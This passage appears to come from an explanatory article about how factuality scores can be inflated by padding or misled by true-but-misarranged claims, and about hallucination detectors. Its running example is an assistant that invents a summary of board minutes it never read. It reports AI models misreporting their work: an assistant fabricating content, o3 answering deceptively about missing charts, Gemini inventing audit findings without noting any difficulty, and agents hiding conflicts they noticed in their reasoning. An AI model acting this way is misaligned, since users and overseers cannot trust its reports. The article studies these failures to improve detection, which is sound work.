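| Mistral 7B, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than Mistral 7B, but its output scored 28 percentage points higher than Mistral's normal biographies because it contained almost nothing of substance.

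Padding can also hide errors. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies with false ones, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies had higher FActScores than the clean ones, but they never scored higher with CORE.

CORE never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, so "the meeting was on 12 March 2026" and "the meeting was in March" can't both count. It chooses among the remaining claims by how informative they are. The weight of a claim c is

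w(c) = −log P(c | H)

Here H is a list of statements that are true of nearly everything in the category, such as "this person exists" for biographies, and P is the probability of the claim given one of those statements. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Claims that follow directly from the list are not counted.

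With a general list for board minutes, CORE would probably remove the Hartwell summary's claims that the document is a set of minutes and that a board met. It would keep the company's name, the date, and Shah's position and absence because they are specific, so the score would be 4/8, or 0.50. But users can write their own list, and they could add the filename and the request to it. CORE would then remove all six true fragments, leaving four unsupported claims and a score of 0. Jiang and colleagues did not test this use, but it would suit partially grounded hallucinations because repeating what the user already supplied would not raise the score.

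Other kinds of score have a similar weakness. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that adding harmless statements could inflate automatic scores. Gharsallah and colleagues report that even empty phrases such as "the document discusses" inflated the scores from two specialised checking models, but had less effect on general language models. The Hartwell summary opens with a similar phrase, "The minutes record".

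### Weighting claims by importance

A specific claim isn't necessarily important. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model label each claim in an answer by how much it mattered to the question, whether or not it was true. The most important claims got the label "vital".

In one study, GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions and then falsified the most important piece of information in each answer. In an answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux" and left the rest alone. For questions with a single correct answer, this lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. Answers contained about 22 claims on average, so one or two errors made little difference to the score. The share of vital claims that were supported fell much further, from 72.8% to 48.7%.

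Wanner and colleagues also tried failing every answer with at least one unsupported vital claim. This rule failed 89.5% of the falsified answers, but also 45.0% of the unaltered ones. Some of those unaltered answers probably deserved to fail, since GPT-4o makes mistakes of its own. On open-ended requests, such as one for a biography, the rule failed 73.8% of the falsified answers and 52.7% of the unaltered ones. Those answers contained about 11 vital claims each, so there were many more chances for at least one to be unsupported.

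Factual precision also doesn't measure omissions. When GPT-4o removed the key information instead of falsifying it, the average FActScore for single-answer questions hardly changed. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore adds a measure of recall, the share of relevant facts in the source that the answer includes, and gives more weight to important facts. An assistant that never received the Hartwell minutes would score poorly on recall against the real document, however many true fragments it repeated.

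*MAD-Fact* (2025) sets the weights by asking several models the same question and counting how many answers contain each fact. This makes sense for public knowledge. But if the question were about private minutes that none of the models had read, all the answers would be guesses, and the weights would only show what minutes usually contain.

### True claims in a false account

Padding and equal weights affect the scores of answers that contain false claims. Checking claims one by one has a separate problem even when the claims are true, because it ignores how they fit together.

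Chiang and Lee studied biographies of people who share a name. In one example, a model wrote about Dick Hanley using Wikipedia passages about two men with that name, a swimmer and an American football coach. It combined the swimmer's birth in 1936 with the coach's death in 1970. Wikipedia supports each date for one of the men, so the biography had a FActScore of 100% even though it described no real person.

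D-FActScore, a corrected version of FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the single Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks all the group's claims against it. Annotators used both scores to rate 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
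| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama ranks above Tulu on FActScore but below it on the corrected score. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raised its FActScore, but worse at telling the people apart. Current models may confuse people less often, but the flaw in the score would remain. An assistant with the minutes of two Hartwell meetings could make the same mistake by giving the March date for a vote held in April.

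The order of events can mislead too. MontageLie, the benchmark of reordered stories that Zheng and colleagues built, contains 1,303 source texts, each with a correct summary and four misleading versions. They used AUC to measure how well different scores separated the correct summaries from the misleading ones. AUC is the chance that a correct summary scores higher than a misleading one, so random guessing would give 50%.

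| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| ROUGE (three versions) | 54–55% |
| SummaC (two versions) | 52% and 56% |
| FActScore | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text | 64% |
| DoveScore | 65% |

FActScore, which splits a story into claims and checks each one, did no better than chance. It used GPT-4o-mini to check the claims, and the same model scored 14 points higher when it judged the whole story at once. The only error in the story was the order of events, and splitting the story into claims removed that order.

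DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to put that order back. It separates events from descriptions, then multiplies the share of correct events by an order score, which is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a story has eight correct events and two correct descriptions, but half of the event pairs are reversed, its DoveScore is

0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

FActScore would give the same story a score of 1. In practice, DoveScore was only one point better than having GPT-4o-mini judge the whole text, and neither was reliable. All the models in the experiment are small or old by today's standards, so a current model might do better as a judge.

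### Wrong claims and wrong answers

Developers can report errors as a share of claims or as a share of responses, and the choice can change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives both, using prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims with a minor or major error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower. For gpt-5-main, a faster model, the reductions compared with GPT-4o were 26% for claims and 44% for responses.

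One of these measures counts claims, while the other counts whole responses and leaves out minor errors. The larger reduction in the response measure could therefore mean that major errors fell more than minor ones, or that the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer responses.

The number of flawed answers depends on how concentrated the errors are. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 20 claims each and gets 70 of the 2,000 claims wrong, a claim-level error rate of 3.5%. If no answer has more than one error, 70 answers are flawed. If each flawed answer has seven errors, only 10 are. Partially grounded hallucinations resemble the second case, because once the source is missing, nearly everything that depends on it is wrong. A model can therefore have a low claim-level error rate and still give a few useless answers.

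OpenAI used a language model with web access to find the errors. Human reviewers independently judged the claims the model had picked out and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI looked through the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to find real errors the humans had missed. That conclusion supports using the model, but OpenAI was checking its own test. The comparison also provides little information about claims the model failed to pick out.

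### When an average works better

A grader's mistakes distort an average score less than an all-or-nothing one. Suppose an answer contains 20 true claims and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of true claims at random. The answer's factual precision would be about 0.95 instead of 1. But the chance that the grader rejects at least one claim is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a rule that fails any answer with an unsupported claim would usually fail this one.

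Averages also treat long answers more fairly than an all-or-nothing rule, which would favour the model that writes less. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has an 82% chance of containing no errors, and one with 40 claims has a 45% chance. Min and colleagues make a related argument for partial credit. In their example, one biography has two-thirds of its claims supported and another has a tenth, and a strict rule would give both zero.

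Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether faithfulness scores follow gradual changes in quality. They took 100 questions with answers from Wikipedia and had a language model write five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one full of errors. They measured the correlation between the level of corruption and the score, where −1 is perfect. When Llama 3.3 70B judged each answer as a whole, the correlation was −0.74. When it only split the answers into claims and a small entailment model checked them, the correlation was −0.83. The best result was −0.87, from the claim-based pipeline RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini.

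The design of this test suits averages, though. The researchers spread the errors fairly evenly over the versions, mixed important and minor facts at each step, and avoided changing details that also appeared in the question. RAGAS gave the most corrupted answers an average score of about 0.2, which matches the fifth of the facts left unchanged. That score is sensible for an answer that is one-fifth true, but it doesn't show whether the true fifth is useful to the reader.

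An average faithfulness score works well for comparing models on similar tasks if the claims matter about equally and models aren't rewarded for padding their answers. Biographies roughly meet these conditions, but a summary of a missing file doesn't, because the user supplied all the supported claims and wanted only the other claims.

### What current grounding benchmarks do

FACTS Grounding, one of the main public benchmarks for answers about documents, uses the strict rule. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer. An answer passes only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. Three language models judge the answers, and a model's final score is the average share of its answers that pass.

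Using several judges matters because the judges tended to rate answers from their own model about 3% higher. Jacovi and colleagues also compared the judges with human labels on 402 answers, using seven sets of instructions. When they asked GPT-4o for a single verdict on the whole answer, it passed 94% of the answers that people had labelled as ungrounded. When it had to label each sentence first, it passed 32%. With the best instructions they found for the other two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 45% of the ungrounded answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56%.

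These results suggest that a judge reading the whole answer can easily overlook an invented claim among supported ones. They also show that a program can check each sentence separately and still fail the whole answer if one is unsupported, rather than averaging the scores. Tools that mark the exact unsupported words go further.

The second version of the benchmark uses the same prompts with newer judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three models from 2025: 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 36.2% for o3. GPT-5 failed about half as often as o3. These scores are shares of acceptable answers, so they can't be compared directly with a FActScore.

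A related benchmark for questions about images separates essential facts from less important ones. An answer must include enough of the essential facts and contradict nothing in the image, common knowledge or a human-written list of facts. In one example, a model's otherwise correct description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it got the colour and position of the artist's signature wrong. A small slip can therefore fail an answer just as a serious error would. The benchmark can also miss an invented detail if nothing on the list or in the image contradicts it.

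FACTS Grounding would fail the Hartwell summary, but it would probably also fail an honest reply such as "I could not read the text of this file", because that reply doesn't summarise any minutes. To stop models from scoring well with vague answers, the benchmark disqualifies an answer and counts it as inaccurate if all three judges agree that it doesn't fulfil the request. Unreadable files don't come up in the test itself, because every prompt includes a document and the benchmark's creators removed PDFs whose text the software had made unreadable. A high score therefore shows that a model usually stays within a document it has received. A missing-input test is needed to check whether the model notices that a document is missing.

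## Can detectors find the invented parts?

A useful detector would show the Hartwell user that the first sentence of the summary is sound and that nothing supports the other two. The four main kinds of detector rely on different evidence.

| Kind of detector | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Span-level detector | The answer and its source | The unsupported words |
| Uncertainty measure | Repeated answers, or the probability of each word | A score for how unsure the model was |
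| Internal signal | Access to the model's internal activity | A score for how the model used its input |
| Second model as checker | The answer or document, sometimes with other records | A verdict or a list of errors |

### Marking unsupported words

Span-level detection compares an answer with its source and marks the exact words the source does not support. Much of this work uses a collection of 17,790 answers from *RAGTruth* by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024). Six language models produced these answers by answering everyday questions from web passages, describing restaurants and bars from database entries and reviews, and summarising news articles. Two people independently marked the unsupported words in each answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, and 78.8% of the time on where it was.

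One answer about 3D ultrasound scans gave weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as the time for the best pictures. According to the source, the scan works best in those weeks, but the best pictures come in weeks 24 to 30. The annotators marked the phrase even though both numbers appear in the source. They also marked details that might be true but had no support, such as a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards.

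To score a detector, researchers compare the characters it marks with those the annotators marked. Suppose 120 characters of an answer are unsupported, and a detector marks 100 characters, of which 60 are among the 120. Its precision is 60/100, or 0.6, and its recall is 60/120, or 0.5. This precision describes the detector, unlike factual precision, which describes the answer. The F1 score combines the two:

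F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.55

The detectors were much better at identifying faulty answers than at locating the unsupported words in them. GPT-4-turbo, working from written instructions, had an F1 of 63.4% for identifying faulty answers but only 28.3% for marking the unsupported words. It found 60.9% of the unsupported text, but more than four-fifths of the text it marked was supported. Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on part of the collection, had F1 scores of 78.7% for answers and 52.7% for words. The detectors also found obvious errors, such as wrong numbers, more reliably than subtle ones, such as an inference that goes beyond the source.

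A smaller and faster detector came from Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*. It works in three steps:

1. It joins the source, the question and the answer into one text of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. A small language model gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported.
3. The detector joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans.

The detector can check about 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. The larger of its two versions had an F1 of 58.9% for marking unsupported words in the RAGTruth answers. It did best on questions (64.4%) and worst on news summaries (44.6%), where it found only 35.5% of the unsupported text. If a source exceeds the length limit and the software cuts it off, correct claims about the missing part could also look invented.

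#### Code, tool output and other documents

AI agents also work with program files, information about code repositories and the output of software tools. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, built a benchmark that includes these inputs. They started with correct answers and had a language model propose one or two small changes to each. A program then made the changes, so the exact position of every error is known. In one example, only the invented function name counts as an error, not the correct code around it. Most of each faulty answer is therefore true, as in many partially grounded hallucinations.

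The researchers trained a new detector, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, on these examples and on older collections. The table compares it with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger general model from OpenAI that received only instructions.

| Type of input | New detector: finding faulty answers (F1) | New detector: marking the words (F1) | gpt-oss-120b: marking the words (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 83.5% | 60.2% | 17.7% |
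| Tool output | 90.7% | 71.9% | 33.1% |
| Research papers | 94.2% | 74.9% | 60.2% |
| Software guides (READMEs) | 98.4% | 86.6% | 66.6% |
| Wikipedia articles | 97.4% | 81.7% | 65.8% |
| RAGTruth | 81.8% | 57.4% | Not tested |

Code is difficult for detectors because a correct answer often has to contain something new. When a programmer asks for a repair, the repaired lines are not in the original file, and general models tended to mark them as fabricated. The original LettuceDetect scored only 17.2% on code. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised checker that gives one verdict per answer, caught every faulty code answer, but only half of the answers it flagged were faulty. Half of the answers in the test were faulty, so it must have flagged nearly every answer, yet its F1 was still 67%.

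The new detector's remaining errors often involve answers that mix true and false details. An answer about a tool's output may be correct except for one version number, count or filename, and an answer about code may use a real field name in the wrong place.

The low score on RAGTruth suggests that the high scores for some other inputs are optimistic. Language models made the RAGTruth errors while doing ordinary tasks, whereas the errors in the five new sets are deliberate edits with exact boundaries. Kovács and colleagues reviewed every code example in the test set but relied only on automated checks for the other new labels.

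A span-level detector given only what the assistant received should mark the last two sentences of the Hartwell summary. But these benchmarks always supply a source, so they don't show whether a detector would.

Even an imperfect detector can help choose between answers. Niu and colleagues took pairs of answers from two models that hallucinated in more than half of their responses. Picking one at random gave a hallucination rate of 52.4%, and picking the one in which the detector marked fewer spans gave 41.1%. Accepting only answers with no marks lowered the rate to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 requests without an acceptable answer.

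### Measuring uncertainty

Uncertainty measures don't need a source, so they can run even when a file is missing. They rely on the idea that details a model invents vary more between answers than details it has learned, as in the two answers about Willison's made-up web address.

The best-known method is semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness. Another program groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each follows from the other. The semantic entropy is

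−Σ p(c) × ln p(c), summed over all groups c

where p(c) is the probability of group c, which can be estimated from its share of the answers. If ten answers about the Hartwell budget give ten different sums, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. If all ten give 12 March 2026 as the date of the meeting, it is 0.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an older measure that treats different wordings as different answers. The models are old, and they answered short questions without documents to consult.

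#### Why averaging hides the invented claims

A model's certainty can vary from claim to claim within a longer answer, so Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into separate claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers then scored each claim by calculating the entropy across those answers and the original claim.

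Averaging the scores over a whole answer would lose much of this information. Suppose the method asks one question about each of the ten claims in the Hartwell summary. For the six true claims, all four answers agree, so the entropy is 0. For the four invented claims, all four answers differ, so the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. The average is 4 × 1.39 ÷ 10, or about 0.55. A summary in which three of the four answers agreed for every claim would have almost the same average, 0.56.

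Token probabilities have the same problem. As a model writes, it gives each possible next token a probability, and a low probability for the chosen token can be a sign of guessing. Suppose an answer has 46 tokens, of which 36 are copied or easy to predict, with a probability of 0.98 each. The other ten are invented and have a probability of 0.3 each. The average (a geometric mean, which is usual for probabilities) is

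(0.98³⁶ × 0.3¹⁰)^(1/46) ≈ 0.76

The answer looks fairly confident even though the model was uncertain about everything it invented. The problem could be worse in real answers, because most of the words in an invented claim are predictable too. In "approved a budget of $4.2 million", the model may be uncertain only about the number.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on RAGTruth that fit this explanation. Perplexity, a common measure based on average token probability, had an AUC of 0.51 for answers from Llama 2 7B, about the same as guessing, and 0.62 for answers from Llama 3 8B. The 0.51 figure is less certain because the paper prints identical perplexity results for Llama 2 7B and 13B, which is probably a copying error.

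One solution is to measure the probabilities only where a claim appears. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image descriptions. Annotators wrote 1,400 statements based on the descriptions, marked the words each statement came from, and labelled it true or false. Simple classifiers that used only the probabilities of those words were nearly as accurate as an image model asked to check each statement, and combining the two methods worked best. In practice, software would have to write the statements and mark the matching words, which people did in this study.

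The study also shows that a word's probability depends heavily on ordinary language patterns. When the researchers gave the model its own description again without the image, the new probabilities had an average correlation of 0.74 with the originals. A word's probability can therefore be low because the wording is unusual or high because the phrase is common.

#### Inventions that never change

If a model makes up the same detail every time, its answers agree and their entropy is zero. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more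 when it is uncertain.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls errors that a model repeats across samples "stubborn" and argues that any method based on disagreement between samples will misclassify them as facts. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that repeated errors were also harder to detect with a signal from within a single run, so the difficulty isn't limited to methods that compare samples.

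Missing inputs can produce this kind of agreement. In the made-up example of the heart X-rays, a model with no image would answer "left" 99% of the time. Its low entropy would show that the answer is easy to predict from the question, but not that the model had received an image. Farquhar and colleagues' method targets wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and they don't claim that it covers cases like this.

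### Signals inside the model

An internal signal can help to distinguish copying from recall. ReDeEP, the method developed by Sun and colleagues, uses two parts of a language model. Attention heads bring in information from earlier text, including any source document. Feed-forward networks add information that the model learned in training. For each token, the method calculates two scores:

- The external context score starts with the 10% of source tokens that an attention head focuses on most. It measures how similar their combined internal representation is to that of the new token.
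- The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's predictions for the next token.

The method adds up the scores for the heads and networks most closely linked to hallucination:

hallucination score = α × knowledge scores − β × context scores

Here α and β are positive weights fitted to labelled examples. A token gets a high score when the model seems to rely more on memory than on the source.

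In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. The researchers disrupted the heads that copy text and strengthened the networks that add knowledge. These changes interfered with truthful answers more than changes to other parts of the model did, so the link is more than a correlation. On RAGTruth, the better of two versions of ReDeEP had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.82 for three Llama models, but it beat the best competing method for each model by only 0.02 to 0.04.

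ReDeEP scores an answer by averaging over its tokens or passages, so copied details can hide invented ones here too. In the Hartwell summary, the words taken from the filename would probably have high context scores and lower the average. Using the separate token scores could avoid this. Sun and colleagues already use them while a model is writing, to make it rely more on the source when a token's score is too high.

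An answer can also copy details from a source and still be wrong, as the ultrasound answer did when it attached real numbers to the wrong statement. A fact recalled from memory can be correct. Sun and colleagues studied only cases in which the model had an accurate and relevant document, so the results don't show what the scores would be when a file is missing. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models.

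#### Looking for mirages when an image is present

A model that describes missing images might also ignore images it receives. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal activity.

To create the labels, the researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer without it, in very similar words. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, said it couldn't answer or expressed uncertainty because the image was missing. They left out unclear cases. They trained the probes on pairs with the same image and slightly different wordings of the same question, so that the probes couldn't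 rely on the topic.

On balanced tests, where guessing is right half the time, basic probes of the models' main internal pathway were right 57% to 75% of the time. A classifier that used only the words in the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time, and did worse than the probes in every matching comparison. The internal activity therefore seems to contain some information that the wording doesn't.

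However, the labels can't show that a model ignored an image. A model might base its answer on an X-ray and still give the answer it would have guessed without one. A model that flags a missing image might also use the image badly when it is there. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the labels as a heuristic and their main finding as a correlation.

Another type of probe used the difference between a model's activity with and without the image, and it was correct up to 97% of the time. That figure is harder to interpret because the researchers also used the run without the image to assign the labels. The probe may only be detecting that the model reported the image was missing.

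The researchers hypothesize that some mirages occur because the model forms something like a false image internally, and others because it answers from the question alone. In either case, the probes classify a whole answer, so they can't separate a correct observation from an invented one in the same description.

### Asking a second model to check

A second model can read a document or an answer and list its errors in plain language. This is easy to set up, but the list can itself be a partially grounded hallucination.

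In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 150 academic papers on supply chains and medicine. Each paper had a misspelling, such as "buisness", a reversed meaning, such as "fragile" for "robust", and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of them.

| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Errors found |
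|---|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Small batches, of 7 and 3 papers | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Six large batches, of 8 papers each | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

With so few errors, the difference between 50% and 60% is not meaningful, but the fall to 2.8% is far too large to be chance. For the large batches, Gemini returned complete tables with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons, with no mention of any difficulty. Many of the findings were invented, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appeared in none of the papers. In one paper that contained the planted phrase "volcano dance", Gemini listed "disco dance" in the right place. Parekh and colleagues suggest that it reconstructed the phrase from partial context.

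In the single papers and small batches, Gemini found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 misspellings and 6 of 12 reversed meanings. Parekh and colleagues conclude that a model is most likely to miss the plausible errors that occur in real documents. That is believable, but a gap of three errors out of 12 could easily be due to chance. In addition, more than half of the absurd phrases in the 60 papers were the same one, "dolphin choir", so they were not independent tests.

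Parekh and colleagues tested one model, with one scored run for each condition. They also gave Gemini the papers' web addresses instead of their text, so they can't tell whether Gemini was overloaded or failed to fetch the papers. The batch sizes make a fetching problem more likely. Gemini found 15 of 21 errors in the larger of the small batches, which had seven papers. The large batches had eight each, and one extra paper is unlikely to explain such a large drop unless earlier batches were still in Gemini's context. If the papers never arrived, Gemini was in the same position as the Hartwell assistant: it had been told which papers to read and what kind of error to look for, and it made up the rest.

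#### Judges with an incomplete record

A checker can also rely on a misleading record even when it has the evidence it needs. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether LLM judges detect that an answer cites an outdated document. They used 48 pairs of internet standards in which a newer document had replaced an older one. The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and, in some versions, a line from a record of replacements.

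Given a correct record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 old documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | With the faulty record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
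| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" barely helped, although the new wording was true. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for three of the judges, but it brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 documents that were still valid, up from none with the same record and no warning.

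The judges left some conflicts between the record and the documents unreported because the reply format had no option for them. When the researchers added one, Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 citations. The other three judges rarely or never used the option.

#### Agents that trust a sub-agent

An agent may also delegate reading to another model, called a sub-agent, and see only its report. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested this with 14 models. Each agent had to summarise three documents and could request a five-sentence summary of each, but could not see the original text. Agents repeated a false claim 40.1% of the time when it replaced a main claim in the summary, and 27.3% of the time when it was added and all the true claims were kept. Agents that answered questions about long documents from a sub-agent's report adopted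 its false claims 94.7% of the time.

Plausible errors again succeeded most often. In a separate test with web search, the agents adopted a believable wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one, 68.0% of the time. They adopted made-up names and implausible numbers 36.9% of the time, and answers to unrelated questions 12.6%.

When the agents adopted false search results or false calculations, they warned the user in only 4.2% of their answers. Yet two Qwen models had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in about 90% of the runs where they went on to report a false calculation. Without the source text, an agent has little to verify a sub-agent's claims against, and telling agents to verify conflicting results reduced adoption of the sub-agent's false claims only from 39.0% to 35.2% on average across six models.

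### Matching quotations and figures

Parekh and colleagues recommend searching the source for every quotation that a checker reports. A program can do this without a language model, by taking each quotation, name and number from the answer and looking for the same characters in the source. This search would have rejected the "telepathic squirrel". It would also have caught the false quotations in the Ars Technica story, if someone had compared them with Shambaugh's blog.

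In the Hartwell case, the program would search the filename and the request. It would find "Hartwell" and "Priya Shah", but not "$4.2 million", "7 votes to 2" or "16 April 2026". It would also fail to find "12 March 2026", because the filename gives the date as "2026-03-12". The program therefore has to convert dates and numbers to a standard form first. Even then, it will miss an invented claim that contains no distinctive text, such as the appointment of a new finance chief.

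A match shows only that the words or figures are in the source. Suppose the real minutes contain this sentence: "The treasurer proposed a budget of $4.2 million, and the board rejected it by 7 votes to 2." Every figure in the assistant's claim about the budget would match, although the board did the opposite of what the assistant reported. An assistant could even quote the first half word for word as evidence that the budget passed. To catch the error, a person or a model has to read the whole sentence and compare its meaning with the claim.

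Checking an answer against the whole document sometimes isn't enough either. In the study by Shah and colleagues, an answer could quote a standard perfectly and still be wrong because a newer standard had replaced it. A search of the old document would find every quoted word and miss the error.

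## Why do a few true details make a false account convincing?

Most people decide whether to believe an AI answer by reading it, without running a detector or checking every figure against the source. A reader of the Hartwell summary already knows when the board met and who the deputy chair is, and can see that the summary has both right. It is sensible to trust the rest for that reason if the assistant could only have got those details from the minutes.

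Psychologists have found other reasons why people accept detailed or familiar-sounding claims. Each reason explains only part of the effect, because few of the experiments used details that the reader knew to be true.

### A correct detail as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let R mean that the assistant read the file, and D that its summary gives the right date. Then

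P(R|D) = P(D|R) × P(R) ÷ [P(D|R) × P(R) + P(D|not R) × P(not R)]

P(R) is how likely the reader thinks R is before seeing the summary, and P(R|D) is how likely it should seem afterwards. Suppose the reader starts at 0.6, and expects an assistant that has read the file to give the right date with a probability of 0.95. The result then depends on P(D|not R), the chance that an assistant without the file would also get the date right. A reader who thinks it would have to guess might put this at 0.02:

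0.95 × 0.6 ÷ (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4) = 0.57 ÷ 0.578 ≈ 0.99

But the date is in the filename, so an assistant without the file would probably give it too. If that chance is 0.9, the answer is

0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.57 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.61

The date now gives the reader almost no information. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in their assumption about where the date came from.

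The mistake carries over to the invented claims. Suppose the reader thinks the budget figure is 95% likely to be right if the assistant read the file, and almost certainly wrong otherwise. The figure is then about 94% likely to be right by the first calculation and about 58% by the second.

More details from the same source make the mistake worse. The Hartwell summary contains six true fragments. A reader who treats them as six independent guesses, each with a 0.02 chance of being right, will be practically certain that the assistant read the minutes. If the chance is 0.9 for each, all six together raise that belief only from 0.6 to 0.67. Even 0.67 is too high, because an assistant that copies the date from a filename will usually copy the company's name too, so the details aren't independent evidence.

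Receiving a summary is also evidence that the assistant has the file. Suppose an assistant with the file always writes a summary, and the reader expects an assistant without it to admit the problem 95% of the time. Any summary should then raise the reader's confidence that the assistant has the file from 0.6 to 0.97. But OpenAI's o3 gave deceptive answers to 87% of the questions about missing charts. If an assistant without the file writes a summary that often, receiving one should raise the reader's confidence only to 0.63.

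On this account, details should persuade the user only if they appear in neither the filename nor the request. Suppose the user has heard from a colleague that the treasurer resigned at the meeting, but didn't tell the assistant. If the summary reports the resignation, it is unlikely to be a lucky guess, and a belief of 0.99 is justified.

### Trivial details in testimony

Jurors face a similar problem when a witness remembers something unimportant. Bell's online article *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes two experiments on mock jurors that Bell and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. In the second, college students read a short summary of a criminal case. The prosecution's eyewitness identified the defendant as the culprit, and the defence's eyewitness said it was someone else.

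Jurors read about a case in which the culprit had dropped some shopping. In one version, the defence witness mentioned only "a few store items", and in another she named a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. The added detail made no significant difference when nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items. When somebody asked and the prosecution witness said she could not remember them, 47% of the jurors who read the vague version voted to convict, compared with 6% of those who read the detailed one.

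Bell concludes that the jurors used details about the shopping to judge each witness's memory. They also rated the defence witness's memory for the culprit's face as better when she named the items. This resembles the reasoning in the Hartwell example, where a correct date seems to show that the assistant had the minutes. However, the jurors could not check what the culprit had dropped, so the experiment shows that specific details can persuade people whether or not the details are true.

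The jurors' inference may also have been wrong. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about peripheral details. Remembering the shopping well may therefore be a poor sign that a witness remembers the face, much as a correct date is a poor sign that an assistant has read the minutes.

The effect is also less general than these verdicts suggest. In the first of the 1989 experiments, details unrelated to the crime influenced the jurors' judgments of guilt. But Bell and Jones (1994) found no significant effect of minor details on how honest a person seemed in any of four studies. Judging someone's honesty is different from judging their memory, so these results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, but they are a reason not to expect every extra detail to persuade.

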